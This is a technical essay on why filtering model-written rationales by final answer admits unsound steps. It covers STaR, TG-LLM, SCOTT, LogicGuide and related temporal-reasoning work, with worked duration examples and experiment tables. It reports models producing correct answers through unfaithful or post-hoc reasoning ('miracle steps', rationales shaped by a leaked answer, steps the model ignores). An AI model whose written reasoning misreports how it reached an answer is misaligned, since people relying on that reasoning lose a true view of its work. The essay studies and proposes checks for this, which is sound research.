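The usual evidence that correct answers come with correct steps is a hand check by Wei and colleagues in 2022, which found at most two lucky answers in 50. The rationales came from LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model, and the problems from GSM8K. One lucky answer was to a problem about how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculates that each group has 12 penguins and answers 12, without subtracting either group from 36. The answer is correct only because the remaining group is also a third.

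A few other rationales had smaller faults, such as an irrelevant statement or a badly written equation. Of the 50, 43 were as good as a person's. With a sample this small, two in 50 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%.

LaMDA solved only 14.3% of the GSM8K problems, so most of its rationales were bad and failed the filter. Just 4% of those that passed were unsound, so unsound rationales must have reached the right number less than 1% of the time. If the same model had written the same proportion of sound rationales for true-or-false questions, about three quarters of those that passed would have been unsound. Wei and colleagues warned that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer by chance on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

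Zelikman and colleagues also warn that, in STaR, questions that are easy to guess correctly produce many poor rationales, and they call filtering these out an open problem. GPT-J generated one rationale for a question in which a squirrel runs up to its home and a small dog barks up at something. The rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree". The statement about squirrels is true and the answer is correct, but the statement doesn't support the answer.

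Stronger models make these mistakes too. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for correct answers only. They sorted its unsound but correct solutions to competition problems into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
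| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and declares a rule | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the right value after some confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

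To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. One test was the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are probably part of the explanation. The correct answer is much more likely to be among 64 candidates than to be the one the model gives, but these results show that *g* can be well above chance even when there are a thousand possible answers. Memory could have the same effect in temporal datasets about real people.

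They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved unsoundly. GPT-5 reached 4 of its 29 correct answers through unsound solutions, and o4-mini reached 12 of its 25 that way. These rates are probably much higher than usual because of how they chose the problems.

### A wrong duration with the right answer

Comparisons of durations are especially prone to errors that don't change the answer. For example, Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a man's company (2005 to 2013) lasted longer than his marriage (1970 to 2010). The correct answer is "false", because the company lasted 8 years and the marriage lasted 40.

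The computed facts in the prompt leave out 2013, so they don't give the company's 8 years. They do include "2007 − 2005 = 2", where 2007 is the year the man won a prize. It is the only supplied subtraction that starts from the year the company began, which makes it an easy line to copy by mistake. The paper doesn't show what GPT-3.5 wrote, but it is simple to calculate which replies would pass. Suppose the reply is:

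> The company lasted 2007 − 2005 = 2 years. The marriage lasted 2010 − 1970 = 40 years. 2 is less than 40, so the answer is false.

The filter keeps the rationale even though the company's duration is wrong by a factor of four. It would keep it with any end year up to 2045, because the answer would change only if the company had lasted more than 40 years. Errors about the marriage are almost as likely to pass. If the model is right about the company and has the marriage ending in 2010, it can put the wedding in any year up to 2002 and still get the right answer.

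For rationales with wrong dates on this question, *g* is therefore close to 1 rather than 0.5, and the filter checks little more than whether the model compared the durations in the right direction. If *g* were exactly 1, the filter would remove nothing, and the unsound share of the kept rationales would be 1 − *s*, or 40% in the earlier example.

A developer could catch such slips by asking for both durations in the answer to every comparison question, or by choosing pairs of events with similar durations, so that a small error can reverse the answer.

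### TG-LLM's score

Xiong and colleagues don't train on every rationale that passes the filter. They choose among them at random, with probabilities based on a score they adapted from SCOTT, an earlier method for training a small model on a larger one's rationales. For a rationale *c*, a question *q* (which here includes the timeline and the computed facts) and the correct answer *a\**, the score is

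> score(c) = log P(a* | q, c) + γ G(c)
>
> G(c) = log [ P(a* | q, c) / P̄(a′ | q, c) ]

*P(a\* | q, c)* is the probability that a model gives the correct answer after reading the question and the rationale. *P̄(a′ | q, c)* is the average probability of the wrong answers, and γ is a weight that the developers set. For answers longer than one token (a word or part of a word), the log probability is an average over the tokens. A softmax then turns the scores into sampling probabilities, so each rationale's chance of selection is proportional to *e* raised to its score.

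The term *G* lowers the score of a rationale that leaves a wrong answer nearly as likely as the right one. Sampling rationales instead of always taking the highest-scoring one keeps some variety in the training data. Both are sensible, but neither measures whether the steps are true.

Take two rationales for the company question. One is sound and stops after "8 years" and "40 years". The other has the false 2 years and closes with "thus, the answer is False". The probabilities below are made up for illustration, with γ = 1 and natural logarithms:

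| | Sound, no closing sentence | Unsound, with closing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "false" (correct) | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| log P | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| G | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Score | 2.09 | 4.59 |
| Chance of selection | 8% | 92% |

The unsound rationale scores much higher because it states the answer, and a model that has just read the answer can predict it. In the examples that Xiong and colleagues print, the rationale also ends with a sentence that states the answer. If every rationale does this, all the probabilities will be close to 1, and the score will magnify tiny differences between them. A rationale that makes the answer 99.9% likely would be chosen about ten times as often as one that makes it 99% likely, although the difference might come only from phrasing.

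Deleting the closing sentence before scoring would help with this, but it wouldn't separate the two rationales, because "2 years and 40 years" points to "false" as clearly as "8 years and 40 years" does. Any score based only on how well a rationale predicts the correct answer has the same limitation as the filter.

The problem also affects methods that grade individual steps by their results. One common method has a model continue from a given step several times and counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) points out that the model may repair an earlier error as it continues, so the wrong step is still counted as correct. In the company question, the model could reach the right answer without repairing the error.

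Predictive scores are better for finding steps that add nothing. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examines rationales about whether a claim is misinformation and estimates how much each step contributes to the verdict. Many rationales with correct verdicts still contained steps that were useless or pointed toward the wrong verdict, and very few contained enough useful steps to support the correct one.

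### Training only on certified steps

The best evidence that a stricter filter can improve a bootstrapped model comes from logic puzzles. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool called LogicGuide and tests it on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false puzzles with rules such as "Every wumpus is feisty". The model first translates the puzzle's assumptions into formal logic. For each inference, a theorem-proving program lists every statement that follows in one step, and the model must pick one from the list. The model also writes an ordinary sentence after each formal one.

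They then ran two rounds of STaR with the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA. In each, the model attempted 200 puzzles that took between one and five steps, and they fine-tuned it on its successes. They compared three ways of choosing those:

| Rationales used for training | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| All correct answers, without LogicGuide | No meaningful gain |
| All correct answers, with LogicGuide | From 72% to 80% after one round |
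| Only correct answers that LogicGuide certified | Up to 86% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions with LogicGuide, because their rationales have the same format. In some rationales, the model made a few valid inferences, got stuck and guessed. The answer filter kept these rationales when the guess was right, while the certified version left them out. The other comparison is harder to interpret because LogicGuide changes both the style and the soundness of the rationales.

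However, the ordinary filter sometimes helps on true-or-false questions. Poesia and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles and tested it on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions from graduate admissions exams. Its accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% after training on ordinary solutions, and to 65% after training on solutions written using LogicGuide. GPT-3.5 was stronger than LLaMA, so a larger share of its correct solutions probably had sound reasoning.

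A certificate guarantees that the inferences are valid, but not that the model translated the text into logic correctly. If the model drops a "not" when it formalises a sentence, it can then reason validly to a wrong answer. Models using LogicGuide formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions. Bad translations usually left them unable to derive anything. When they ran out of inferences, they declined to answer 78% of the time, whereas models without LogicGuide almost always guessed.

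Unsound training rationales don't always lower accuracy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes more recent experiments on synthetic school mathematics problems whose steps a program can verify. Scrambling the tokens in 10% of the sentences in the training rationales left accuracy nearly unchanged, even though none of the rationales the model then wrote passed verification. Perhaps the lucky guesses in the LogicGuide experiment did more harm because they taught the model to guess. Either way, a developer who wants readable and truthful rationales can't rely on accuracy to show whether the training data was sound.

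### Checking temporal steps with a program

Temporal rationales are easier to check than most. In TGQA, the true timeline is already available, and TG-LLM's rationales have a regular form: a start, an end and a subtraction for each event, then a comparison. A program could check one as follows:

1. Find every date, subtraction and comparison in the text, along with the event it belongs to.
2. Look up each event in the temporal graph and confirm its start and end.
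3. Recalculate each subtraction and comparison.
4. Confirm that the parts connect. The years in a subtraction must be the end and start of the event in question, the numbers compared must be the results of those subtractions, and the answer must follow from the comparison.
5. Report the first step that fails.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) also defines a verifier as a function that returns the position of the first faulty step, or infinity if there is none. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators judge the final answer separately from the steps and mark the earliest false statement, even if the model corrects it later. They don't count exploration as an error. A checker for modern reasoning models would need a similar rule, since these models often try an approach and abandon it.

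Here is how five rationales for the company question would fare. All of them answer "false", so the answer filter keeps them all.

| Rationale | Arithmetic | Dates | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 − 2005 = 8, 2010 − 1970 = 40, and 8 is less than 40 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, but with 2013 − 2005 = 7 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "The company ended in 2007", so 2007 − 2005 = 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
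| 2007 − 2005 = 2, with no statement about when the company ended | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Correct durations, then "the company started later, so it was shorter" | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The error in the fourth rationale is the hardest to spot. Both years are on the timeline, and the subtraction is correct and comes straight from the prompt. The only mistake is using 2007, which is the year of the prize. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, errors of connection were common even in models trained only on valid rationales. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers had rationales with invalid steps. More than half of those rationales passed every check of form and arithmetic, and failed only when the program checked whether each step used the right quantities.

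A calculator alone is therefore a weak filter. If it removed half of the unsound rationales that pass the answer filter, the unsound share in the true-or-false example would fall from 25% to 14%. A full checker that removed 90% of those rationales would reduce the share to about 4%, even if it also rejected 10% of the sound ones.

A checker can also give partial credit. In *TimeThink* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about videos, the reward for each step is the overlap between the time interval it mentions and the relevant part of the video, divided by the total span the two cover. By this measure, a rationale that gives the company's dates as 2005 to 2007 would score 2/8, or 0.25. Naming a very long interval to be safe doesn't help, since 1970 to 2013 would score only 8/43, or 0.19. *Memory-T1* (2025) applies a related idea to agents that search past conversations, rewarding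 them for citing the right conversations and time period as well as for the right answer.

### What the program would miss

The most practical difficulty is differences in wording. In TG-LLM's example, the timeline records that the man "created" the company, while the question is about the period when he "owned" it. A program that looks for exact matches would reject a good rationale. Loosening the match lets more errors through, and rejecting everything the program can't parse makes the training data even more uniform.

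The temporal graph can also be wrong, especially for TimeQA and TempReason, where GPT-3.5 built the timelines. If a timeline has a wrong date, a checker will accept rationales that repeat it and reject those that give the correct date. A date can also match the timeline without appearing in the story, as in the hinted rationale that found the company's end date by adding 8 to 2005. The checker would have to compare rationales with the story as well to catch such dates.

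Dates given only as years may not show which of two events lasted longer. A marriage from 1947 to 1953 counts as six years, but it could have lasted anything from just over five years to almost seven. An event that counts as seven years may therefore have been shorter than the marriage, but the checker would follow the dataset's convention and accept it as longer. *ChronoSynth* (2026), a system that generates questions from temporal graphs, treats each date as a period of its stated precision, so "1947" means the whole year. A checker that did the same could flag comparisons that the years don't settle.

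*ChronoSynth* also illustrates why one timeline may not be enough to test a method. The system translates each question it generates back into a small program and runs that program on the graph, but it doesn't treat two programs as equivalent just because they return the same answer on one graph. Similarly, a rationale's method can give the right answer on one timeline and the wrong answer on another. Subtracting the company's start year from the prize year gives the right answer for the original timeline. If the marriage had lasted only from 1970 to 1975, the right answer would be "true", because 8 is more than 5, but this method would still give "false". Running each rationale's method on a few altered timelines would expose many such coincidences, including some that a list of permitted steps wouldn't catch.

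Even a perfect checker would establish only that a rationale is sound, not that it is faithful.

### Letting models do the checking

For rationales that a program can't read, developers usually have a model judge them, either a different model or the one that wrote them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a model to look for guessing, skipped steps, and logical or arithmetic errors, and to mark reasoning that contains any of them as flawed even if the answer is correct. Mang and colleagues give their judge a separate marking scheme for each problem and use its marks as the reward in training. This reduced miracle steps by 71%. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

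For temporal questions, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *NeSTR*, have the model rewrite a text as facts with a relation, subject, object, start and end. The model then checks its own conclusions against these facts. Part of that check is whether a fact overlaps with the period in the question, which is true if

> fact start ≤ question end and question start ≤ fact end

A program could decide this correctly every time with two comparisons. With Qwen3-14B, NeSTR averaged 84.5% on questions from TimeQA and TempReason, against 82.3% for TISER, an earlier prompting method that also has the model review its work. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, NeSTR showed no gain over TISER. The two methods differ in several ways, so these scores can't be used to tell how many errors the check found. The review step in AdapTime, the prompting method of Deng and colleagues, is even looser. The model looks for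 sentences in the text that support its answer, so it could confirm "false" in the company question without detecting the wrong duration.

Another option is to compare several rationales for the same question. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes a method that removes steps that don't appear in most of the rationales, on the theory that errors vary more than correct steps. This would work if GPT-3.5 wrote "8 years" four times and "2 years" once. But the prompt in the company question makes one error easy, and if most of the rationales copied "2007 − 2005 = 2", the method would keep the error and might remove the correct step.

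Combining program and model checks seems best. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates rationales into a formal language so that a program can verify the quantities, and uses a model only for the parts that are hard to translate. For TG-LLM's questions, the program could check the dates, the arithmetic and most of the connections, and the model would mainly decide whether "created" and "owned" refer to the same event.

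A program that can check every step could also write the rationales, and for TGQA's fixed question types that would be simpler. But Zelikman and colleagues note that templates work only when a general solution is already known, as it is for subtracting years but not for questions people phrase freely about real articles. Model-written rationales are also more varied, which Xiong and colleagues consider important for training. A reasonable compromise would be to have the model write the rationales and the program reject those that fail its checks, as long as it doesn't reject so many that only template-like text is left.

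## Training on the kept rationales and reading the gains

TG-LLM fine-tunes the student in the usual way on the rationales it keeps after filtering and scoring. This raised the student's accuracy on TGQA and reduced the errors in its written steps. In other experiments, however, models also improved after training on steps that had nothing to do with the question, so these gains don't establish that the student answers better because it now reasons through the steps it writes.

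### TG-LLM's training

Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. They trained two sets of added parameters in parallel, one for extracting the timeline and one for reasoning over it, then ran them in sequence on new stories.

This creates a mismatch. In training, the reasoning part sees only timelines that are correct or have passed a check. In use, it gets whatever timeline the other part extracted, mistakes included. To prepare it for this, Xiong and colleagues altered the training timelines in four ways, which they call graph data augmentation:

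- They removed events that neither the question nor the rationale mentions.
- They replaced relations with synonyms, so that "owned" became "run".
- They replaced the names of people, places and companies with other names of the same type.
- They shifted every date by the same number of years.

When a story was given new names and dates, the question, rationale and answer were changed to match. In one altered copy of John Thompson's story, James Brown owns the Iris Inn from 1952 to 1977 and is married from 1957 to 1963. Every date is ten years later than in the original, so the ownership still lasts 25 years and the marriage 6, and the answer to the question comparing them is still "true".

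These changes make it harder for the student to rely on particular names or years. They don't discourage a habit such as always answering that a business outlasts a marriage, because they keep the type and duration of each event the same. That habit would fail on the TGQA stories in which the marriage lasts longer, but augmentation doesn't make it fail more often.

Training on the rationales creates a similar mismatch. The student trains on finished rationales from GPT-3.5, but in use it has to continue from its own text. If it wrongly writes that Thompson's company closed in 1957, the clean rationales contain no examples of how to recover. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. The usual remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher score each word, but they found that the teacher gives poor guidance once the student's text has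 gone wrong. In their method, the teacher steps in when the student's steps become too improbable and continues from the last good one. The training text keeps both the mistake and the correction. This improved performance on reasoning problems by about 3% on average, though they didn't test temporal questions.

### What each part added

Xiong and colleagues trained versions of the system with some parts left out and tested them on TGQA using two measures. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if the model writes the known answer word for word. The other measure takes the option the model rates most probable from a list of candidates, so wording matters less.

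| Training | Exact match (%) | Choice among candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation: GPT-3.5's rationales, no timeline | 64.6 | 70.5 |
| With the timeline | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| With the timeline and bootstrapping | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| With the timeline, bootstrapping and computed facts | 75.3 | 77.6 |
| With the timeline, bootstrapping and augmentation | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| Full system | 79.7 | 81.9 |

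Bootstrapping added 4.8 points to exact match, about a third of the 15.1-point total gain. Augmentation added slightly more. On the other measure, bootstrapping added only 2.5 points, so perhaps half of its benefit came from the student learning to word its answers as the dataset does. None of these versions tests the answer filter separately from the score that chooses among the rationales that pass it, so the gain can't be credited to either one.

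Plain distillation was a weak starting point, adding less than two points to the 62.8% that Llama 2 scored without fine-tuning when its prompt included one worked example with a rationale. Fine-tuning on answers alone gave 55.0%, which suggests writing steps did help on TGQA. But on the hard version of TimeQA, the student did slightly worse after training on plain rationales (33.2%) than on answers alone (36.2%). On TempReason's questions about single events, the drop was larger, from 33.7% to 25.6%. The full system reached 63.1% and 42.4% on these two tests.

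Xiong and colleagues give an average of 72.3% for the timeline with bootstrapping in their summary, but 75.3% in their results by question type. The summary gives 75.3% for the version with computed facts, so the results by question type may be mislabeled. If so, they reflect the computed facts as well as bootstrapping.

Seven of the nine question types improved in those results, one of them from 38.3% to 64.9%. Another type fell from 72.6% to 49.5%, a drop that the average doesn't show. The key to the question types has a blank entry, so it isn't certain which type this was. If it was a true-or-false type, the student was doing no better than guessing. The full system raised the score for this type to 78.3%.

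### Errors in the student's rationales

Xiong and colleagues also had people read 100 rationales and sort errors into four types. The table gives the percentage of rationales containing each type of error.

| Error | Prompting only | Plain distillation | With bootstrapping | With bootstrapping and augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong information, such as a wrong start date | 13 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
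| Logical inconsistency | 13 | 17 | 13 | 5 |
| False outside knowledge, such as "1978 is after 1983" | 31 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Error in the extracted timeline | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Bootstrapping alone reduced false outside knowledge from 13% to 3% and logical inconsistency from 17% to 13%, but use of wrong information rose from 4% to 6%. If the readers checked 100 rationales for each method, as the figures suggest, that rise is two rationales and could easily be chance, as could the drop from 17% to 13%. The drop in false outside knowledge is probably real, and so is the drop in logical inconsistency once augmentation is added.

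The increase in wrong information still matters because the answer filter often misses a wrong date in a comparison. The filter does catch a claim that 1978 is after 1983, because that error reverses the answer to a question about order.

All of this concerns soundness. The inconsistent rationales come closest to evidence on whether the student used its steps. In one kind, the student writes that event A ended before event B started and then answers that A was still happening when B started, so its answer didn't follow from its own step. If such cases become rarer, the error rate alone can't show whether the student started to use its steps or got better at writing steps that agree with an answer it reaches in some other way.

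### Training the answer to follow the rationale

Xiong and colleagues adapted their selection score from *SCOTT*, a method designed to deal with this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who developed it, began by reading 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for yes-or-no questions, and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. Training on such text does little to teach a student model to connect its rationale with its answer.

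The first half of their method changes how the teacher writes. The teacher sees the correct answer *a\** and picks each word *t* to maximise

> log P(t | q, a\*) + log [ P(t | q, a\*) / P(t | q, a′) ]

Here *q* is the question, the worked examples and the text so far, and *a′* is either a wrong answer or an empty string. The second term favours words that are more probable when the teacher is given the correct answer instead of *a′*. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.4 with either answer, while another has 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.1 with the wrong one. Ordinary decoding picks the first word, but this method, called contrastive decoding, picks the second because its total is −0.11, compared with −0.92 for the first.

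One question was whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. With ordinary decoding, the teacher generated the rationale that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit. With contrastive decoding against the wrong answer, it generated the rationale that the spine supports the body and that a person with back pain would not be able to pick strawberries. Human raters judged that 63% of the contrastive rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of those from ordinary decoding, although agreement between raters was only moderate.

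Contrastive decoding doesn't check whether a statement is true or even helpful. When asked to explain why a dozen pickles are not good for easing hypertension, the teacher wrote that the daily limit for sodium is 2,400 milligrams and that a dozen pickles contain about half a gram, which is well under the limit. Like STaR's hinted rationales, the teacher's rationales are post-hoc.

The second half of the method is more important for faithfulness. The teacher writes a rationale *r′* for a wrong answer *a′*. The student then reads the question and *r′*, and training makes *a′* more probable:

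> loss = − Σ log P(t | q, r′, earlier words of a′), summed over the words *t* of *a′*

For Thompson's story, the teacher might argue for "false" by writing that the company lasted 6 years and the marriage 25. The student would train on "false" after this rationale and on "true" after the sound one. Since the question is the same, the student can't get both right without using the rationale. A keyword marks the examples with wrong answers so that the student doesn't learn them as facts. In principle, this leaves a loophole, because a student could learn to follow its rationale only when the keyword is present.

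Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student on rationales from a 20-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on four sets of commonsense and factual questions. To measure faithfulness, they trained another model to predict the student's answers and calculated

> accuracy with the question and rationale − accuracy with the question alone

If this model correctly predicted 60% of the student's answers from the questions alone and 85% from the questions and rationales together, the score would be 25 points. Both halves of the method raised the score, while the student's accuracy stayed about the same.

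A student that chose its answer first and then wrote a good argument for it would also score highly on this measure, because the argument would make the answer easy to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore also replaced half of the words in the student's rationales at random and had it answer again. For a student trained on rationales written by people, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on them. Accuracy fell further for students trained with contrastive decoding, and further still with the counterfactual examples.

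In these experiments, accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness. The student trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate than the others. Larger students were also more accurate but less faithful, apparently because they could answer well without the rationale.

TG-LLM uses SCOTT's idea for choosing rationales but trains the student only on rationales with correct answers. Adding SCOTT's counterfactual examples would be easy, since a program could swap two durations. But the student would then learn to follow its own steps even when they contradict the timeline in the prompt, so a mistake in copying a date would more often lead to a wrong answer. The benefit would be that anyone who read the steps could find the cause of the error.

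### What later temporal systems reward

TISER, introduced in *Learning to Reason Over Time* (Bazaga, Blloshmi and colleagues, 2025), trains on longer rationales but selects them in the same way. The model reasons about a question, writes out a timeline, reviews its reasoning against the timeline, and then answers. Bazaga and colleagues collected these rationales from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, kept those with the correct final answer, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The training does not reward correct dates or sound steps.

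The prompt for generating this data also gives the model the answer, with an instruction to reason "knowing that the answer is" the one supplied. Even so, GPT-4o answered 8.2% of the TGQA questions wrongly, and DeepSeek-V2.5 22.8%. In one example from another dataset, the question was which team the footballer Conor Sammon played for in February 2014. The timeline lists him at Derby County from 2012 to 2014 and at Ipswich Town from 2014 to 2015, and the dataset's answer is Ipswich Town. GPT-4o reasoned that the move probably happened after February and answered Derby County. It added that its "initial assumption" of Ipswich Town had been incorrect, though it had not written this assumption earlier and evidently took it from the answer in the prompt.

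The timeline doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so GPT-4o's rationale was reasonable. The filter discarded it, but would have kept one with a made-up reason for answering Ipswich Town.

With this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.5% on TGQA, compared with TG-LLM's 79.7%. The comparison favours TISER because Qwen2.5 is newer than TG-LLM's base model, Llama 2, and was also trained on TimeQA and TempReason. When trained on TGQA alone, it scored 80.5%. In the examples Bazaga and colleagues print, the model also receives a finished list of events, whereas TG-LLM had to extract one from a story.

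Without the review stage, the score on TGQA fell to 71.8%. This might mean that the model finds and corrects its errors during review, though a printed example gives some reason for doubt. A marriage ends in 1980, the year the husband dies, and the question is whether it was still happening when he died. The model first reasons that it was not. In its review, it writes that the question is about the truth of the statement and "not the exact timing", and changes its answer to "true". This matches the dataset's answer, but the remark does not justify it. Training on reviews that end in the known answer may have taught the model the dataset's convention for such ties, which it then applies during the review.

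*Memory-T1* (December 2025), the system for searching past conversations, uses reinforcement learning instead of a filter. The model produces eight outputs for each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, how well the cited conversations match the right ones, and how well the dates of those conversations and the events in them fit the period in the question. A program scores the citations by dividing the number of conversations in both lists by the number in at least one. If the model cites conversations 3 and 16 and the right ones are 3 and 9, the overlap is one third.

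A 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% before this training, 51.9% after training with a reward for the answer alone, and 66.9% after training with all three parts of the reward. The test had only 200 questions, but a 15-point difference is too large to be chance, so rewarding the evidence clearly helped. However, the reward doesn't cover written reasoning steps, and the output format has no place for them. The model lists the conversations and then gives an answer such as "19 days".

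Among the temporal systems, *TimeThink*, the 2026 method for questions about videos, comes closest to rewarding steps, because it scores the time interval that each step mentions. Accurate intervals don't show how the model reached its answer, though, because it could learn to name the right interval in every step and get the answer from something else. A model could also cite the right conversations without using them, but this is easier to test because developers can remove a cited conversation and see whether the answer changes.

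### Training on wrong steps

If rationales help a student because it learns to reason through the steps, then training on meaningless steps should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, so that nothing learned earlier could affect the result. Each example had a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a log of the standard search algorithm A\*, and the path from start to goal. The log lists each cell the algorithm considers, with the cell's estimated cost, and a program can replay the log to find any invalid step.

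They trained one model on mazes and solutions only, another with the correct logs, and a third with logs swapped between mazes. A swapped log has the right format, but it describes the search of a different maze. Each model saw 500,000 examples. On 1,000 new mazes of the same kind, the results were:

| Training data | Correct solutions (%) | Valid logs among the correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
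| Solutions only | 10.0 | – |
| Correct logs | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Swapped logs | 83.3 | 0 |

The irrelevant logs helped as much as the correct ones. For models trained on another type of maze, with more open space, the irrelevant logs helped much more. With them, 89.1% of solutions were correct, compared with 56.2% with the correct logs.

The model trained on correct logs may still have used the logs it generated, since almost all of them were valid when its solution was correct. But on harder mazes, where the search was longer than any in the training data, only 52% to 62% of the correct solutions came with a valid log. Since the swapped logs produced the same gain, the gain isn't evidence that the model was following the search.

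It is unclear why an irrelevant log helps at all. The models may use the extra text for computation unrelated to its content, having had 500,000 examples from which to learn how. That training could explain why they benefit, while Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that writing a row of dots before the answer did not help models that had not been trained with dots.

Developers still have reason to worry about unsound rationales. In a smaller version of the experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the logs. Accuracy fell at first and recovered only as the swapped proportion approached 100%. They think consistency matters more than meaning. Bootstrapped data is mostly sound with some bad rationales mixed in, so if temporal questions behave like mazes, those bad rationales would lower accuracy.

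The same research group ran a similar experiment on temporal questions in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), using a dataset about events that happen at the same time. One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also employed by Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct rationale names the relation between the two periods ("during") and quotes the fact about the museum. To make incorrect rationales, the researchers chose a wrong relation and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer.

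| Accuracy (%) after training on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 44.7 | 60.3 | 82.9 |
| Correct rationales | 39.6 | 52.9 | 82.0 |
| Incorrect rationales | 45.6 | 63.9 | 79.3 |

The two small models did better when trained on incorrect rationales than on correct ones. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with incorrect rationales, but with 950 test questions, a difference of 2.7 points could be due to chance. On the question about Hasratyan, the small Llama model trained on incorrect rationales wrote that the fact it needed was his job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959, then answered "History Museum of Armenia".

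Two results limit what this experiment can show. Even after training on incorrect rationales, the models quoted the right fact for 57% to 75% of the questions, so their steps were wrong much less often than those in their training data. Training on correct rationales also never beat training on answers alone, so there was no gain to explain. The rationales may have been too short to be useful, since they quote the relevant fact but don't work through the comparison of dates that identifies it.

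Bhambri and colleagues also asked people to rate four kinds of rationale, with 25 raters for each kind. The correct rationales got 4.86 out of 5 for helping raters understand why the model reached its conclusion. The long rationales from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 3.31, although most of the models did best after training on those. Readers evidently rate how clear an explanation is and have no way of seeing whether it is the right one.

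### When a model stops using its steps

Models can learn to use what they write, and a synthetic study suggests when they do. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on sums with one intermediate step, such as

> 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so 18 − 19 = −1 becomes 96. After training, they replaced the first number in the written step and checked the answer. If 18 is changed to 30, a model that relies on the step will answer 11, because 30 − 19 = 11, which they call stepwise reasoning. A model that ignores the step and works from the original sum will still answer 96, which they call skip-step reasoning. If the number is not replaced, both models write the same correct line.

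With error-free training data, the models learned to reason stepwise, although working directly from the original sum would also have fitted the data perfectly. They probably did so because stepwise reasoning is simpler, since it takes one operation to get the answer from the intermediate step but two from the original sum. When Wang, Alazali and Zhong made the original sum harder, the models kept using the intermediate step even with more errors in the data.

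They then put random errors into the sums and steps but left the final answers alone. With a low enough rate of errors in the steps, the models stayed stepwise. Above a threshold, they changed abruptly. Three of the combinations show the pattern:

| Errors in the original sums | Errors in the steps | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Follows the written step |
| 10% | 10% | Confident only if the sum and the step agree |
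| 1% | 10% | Ignores the written step |

The model that came to ignore its steps had used them earlier in training. It stopped because the original sum predicted the answer more reliably. Wang, Alazali and Zhong warn that long fine-tuning may therefore make a model less faithful, even as its accuracy on the training data improves.

Bootstrapped data resembles the last row of the table. The filter ensures that the final answers are right but lets some wrong steps through, so the question is a more reliable guide to the answer than the rationale is. A student learns to ignore its steps from rationales whose steps point to one answer and whose last line gives another, such as a lucky guess after confused working. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator doesn't catch these errors of connection. Not every wrong step has this effect. In the rationale that gives the company 2 years instead of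 8, the false duration is still shorter than the marriage's 40 years, so a student that follows the steps gets the right answer.

SCOTT's counterfactual examples pair the same question with different answers, so the question predicts the answer less reliably than the rationale does.

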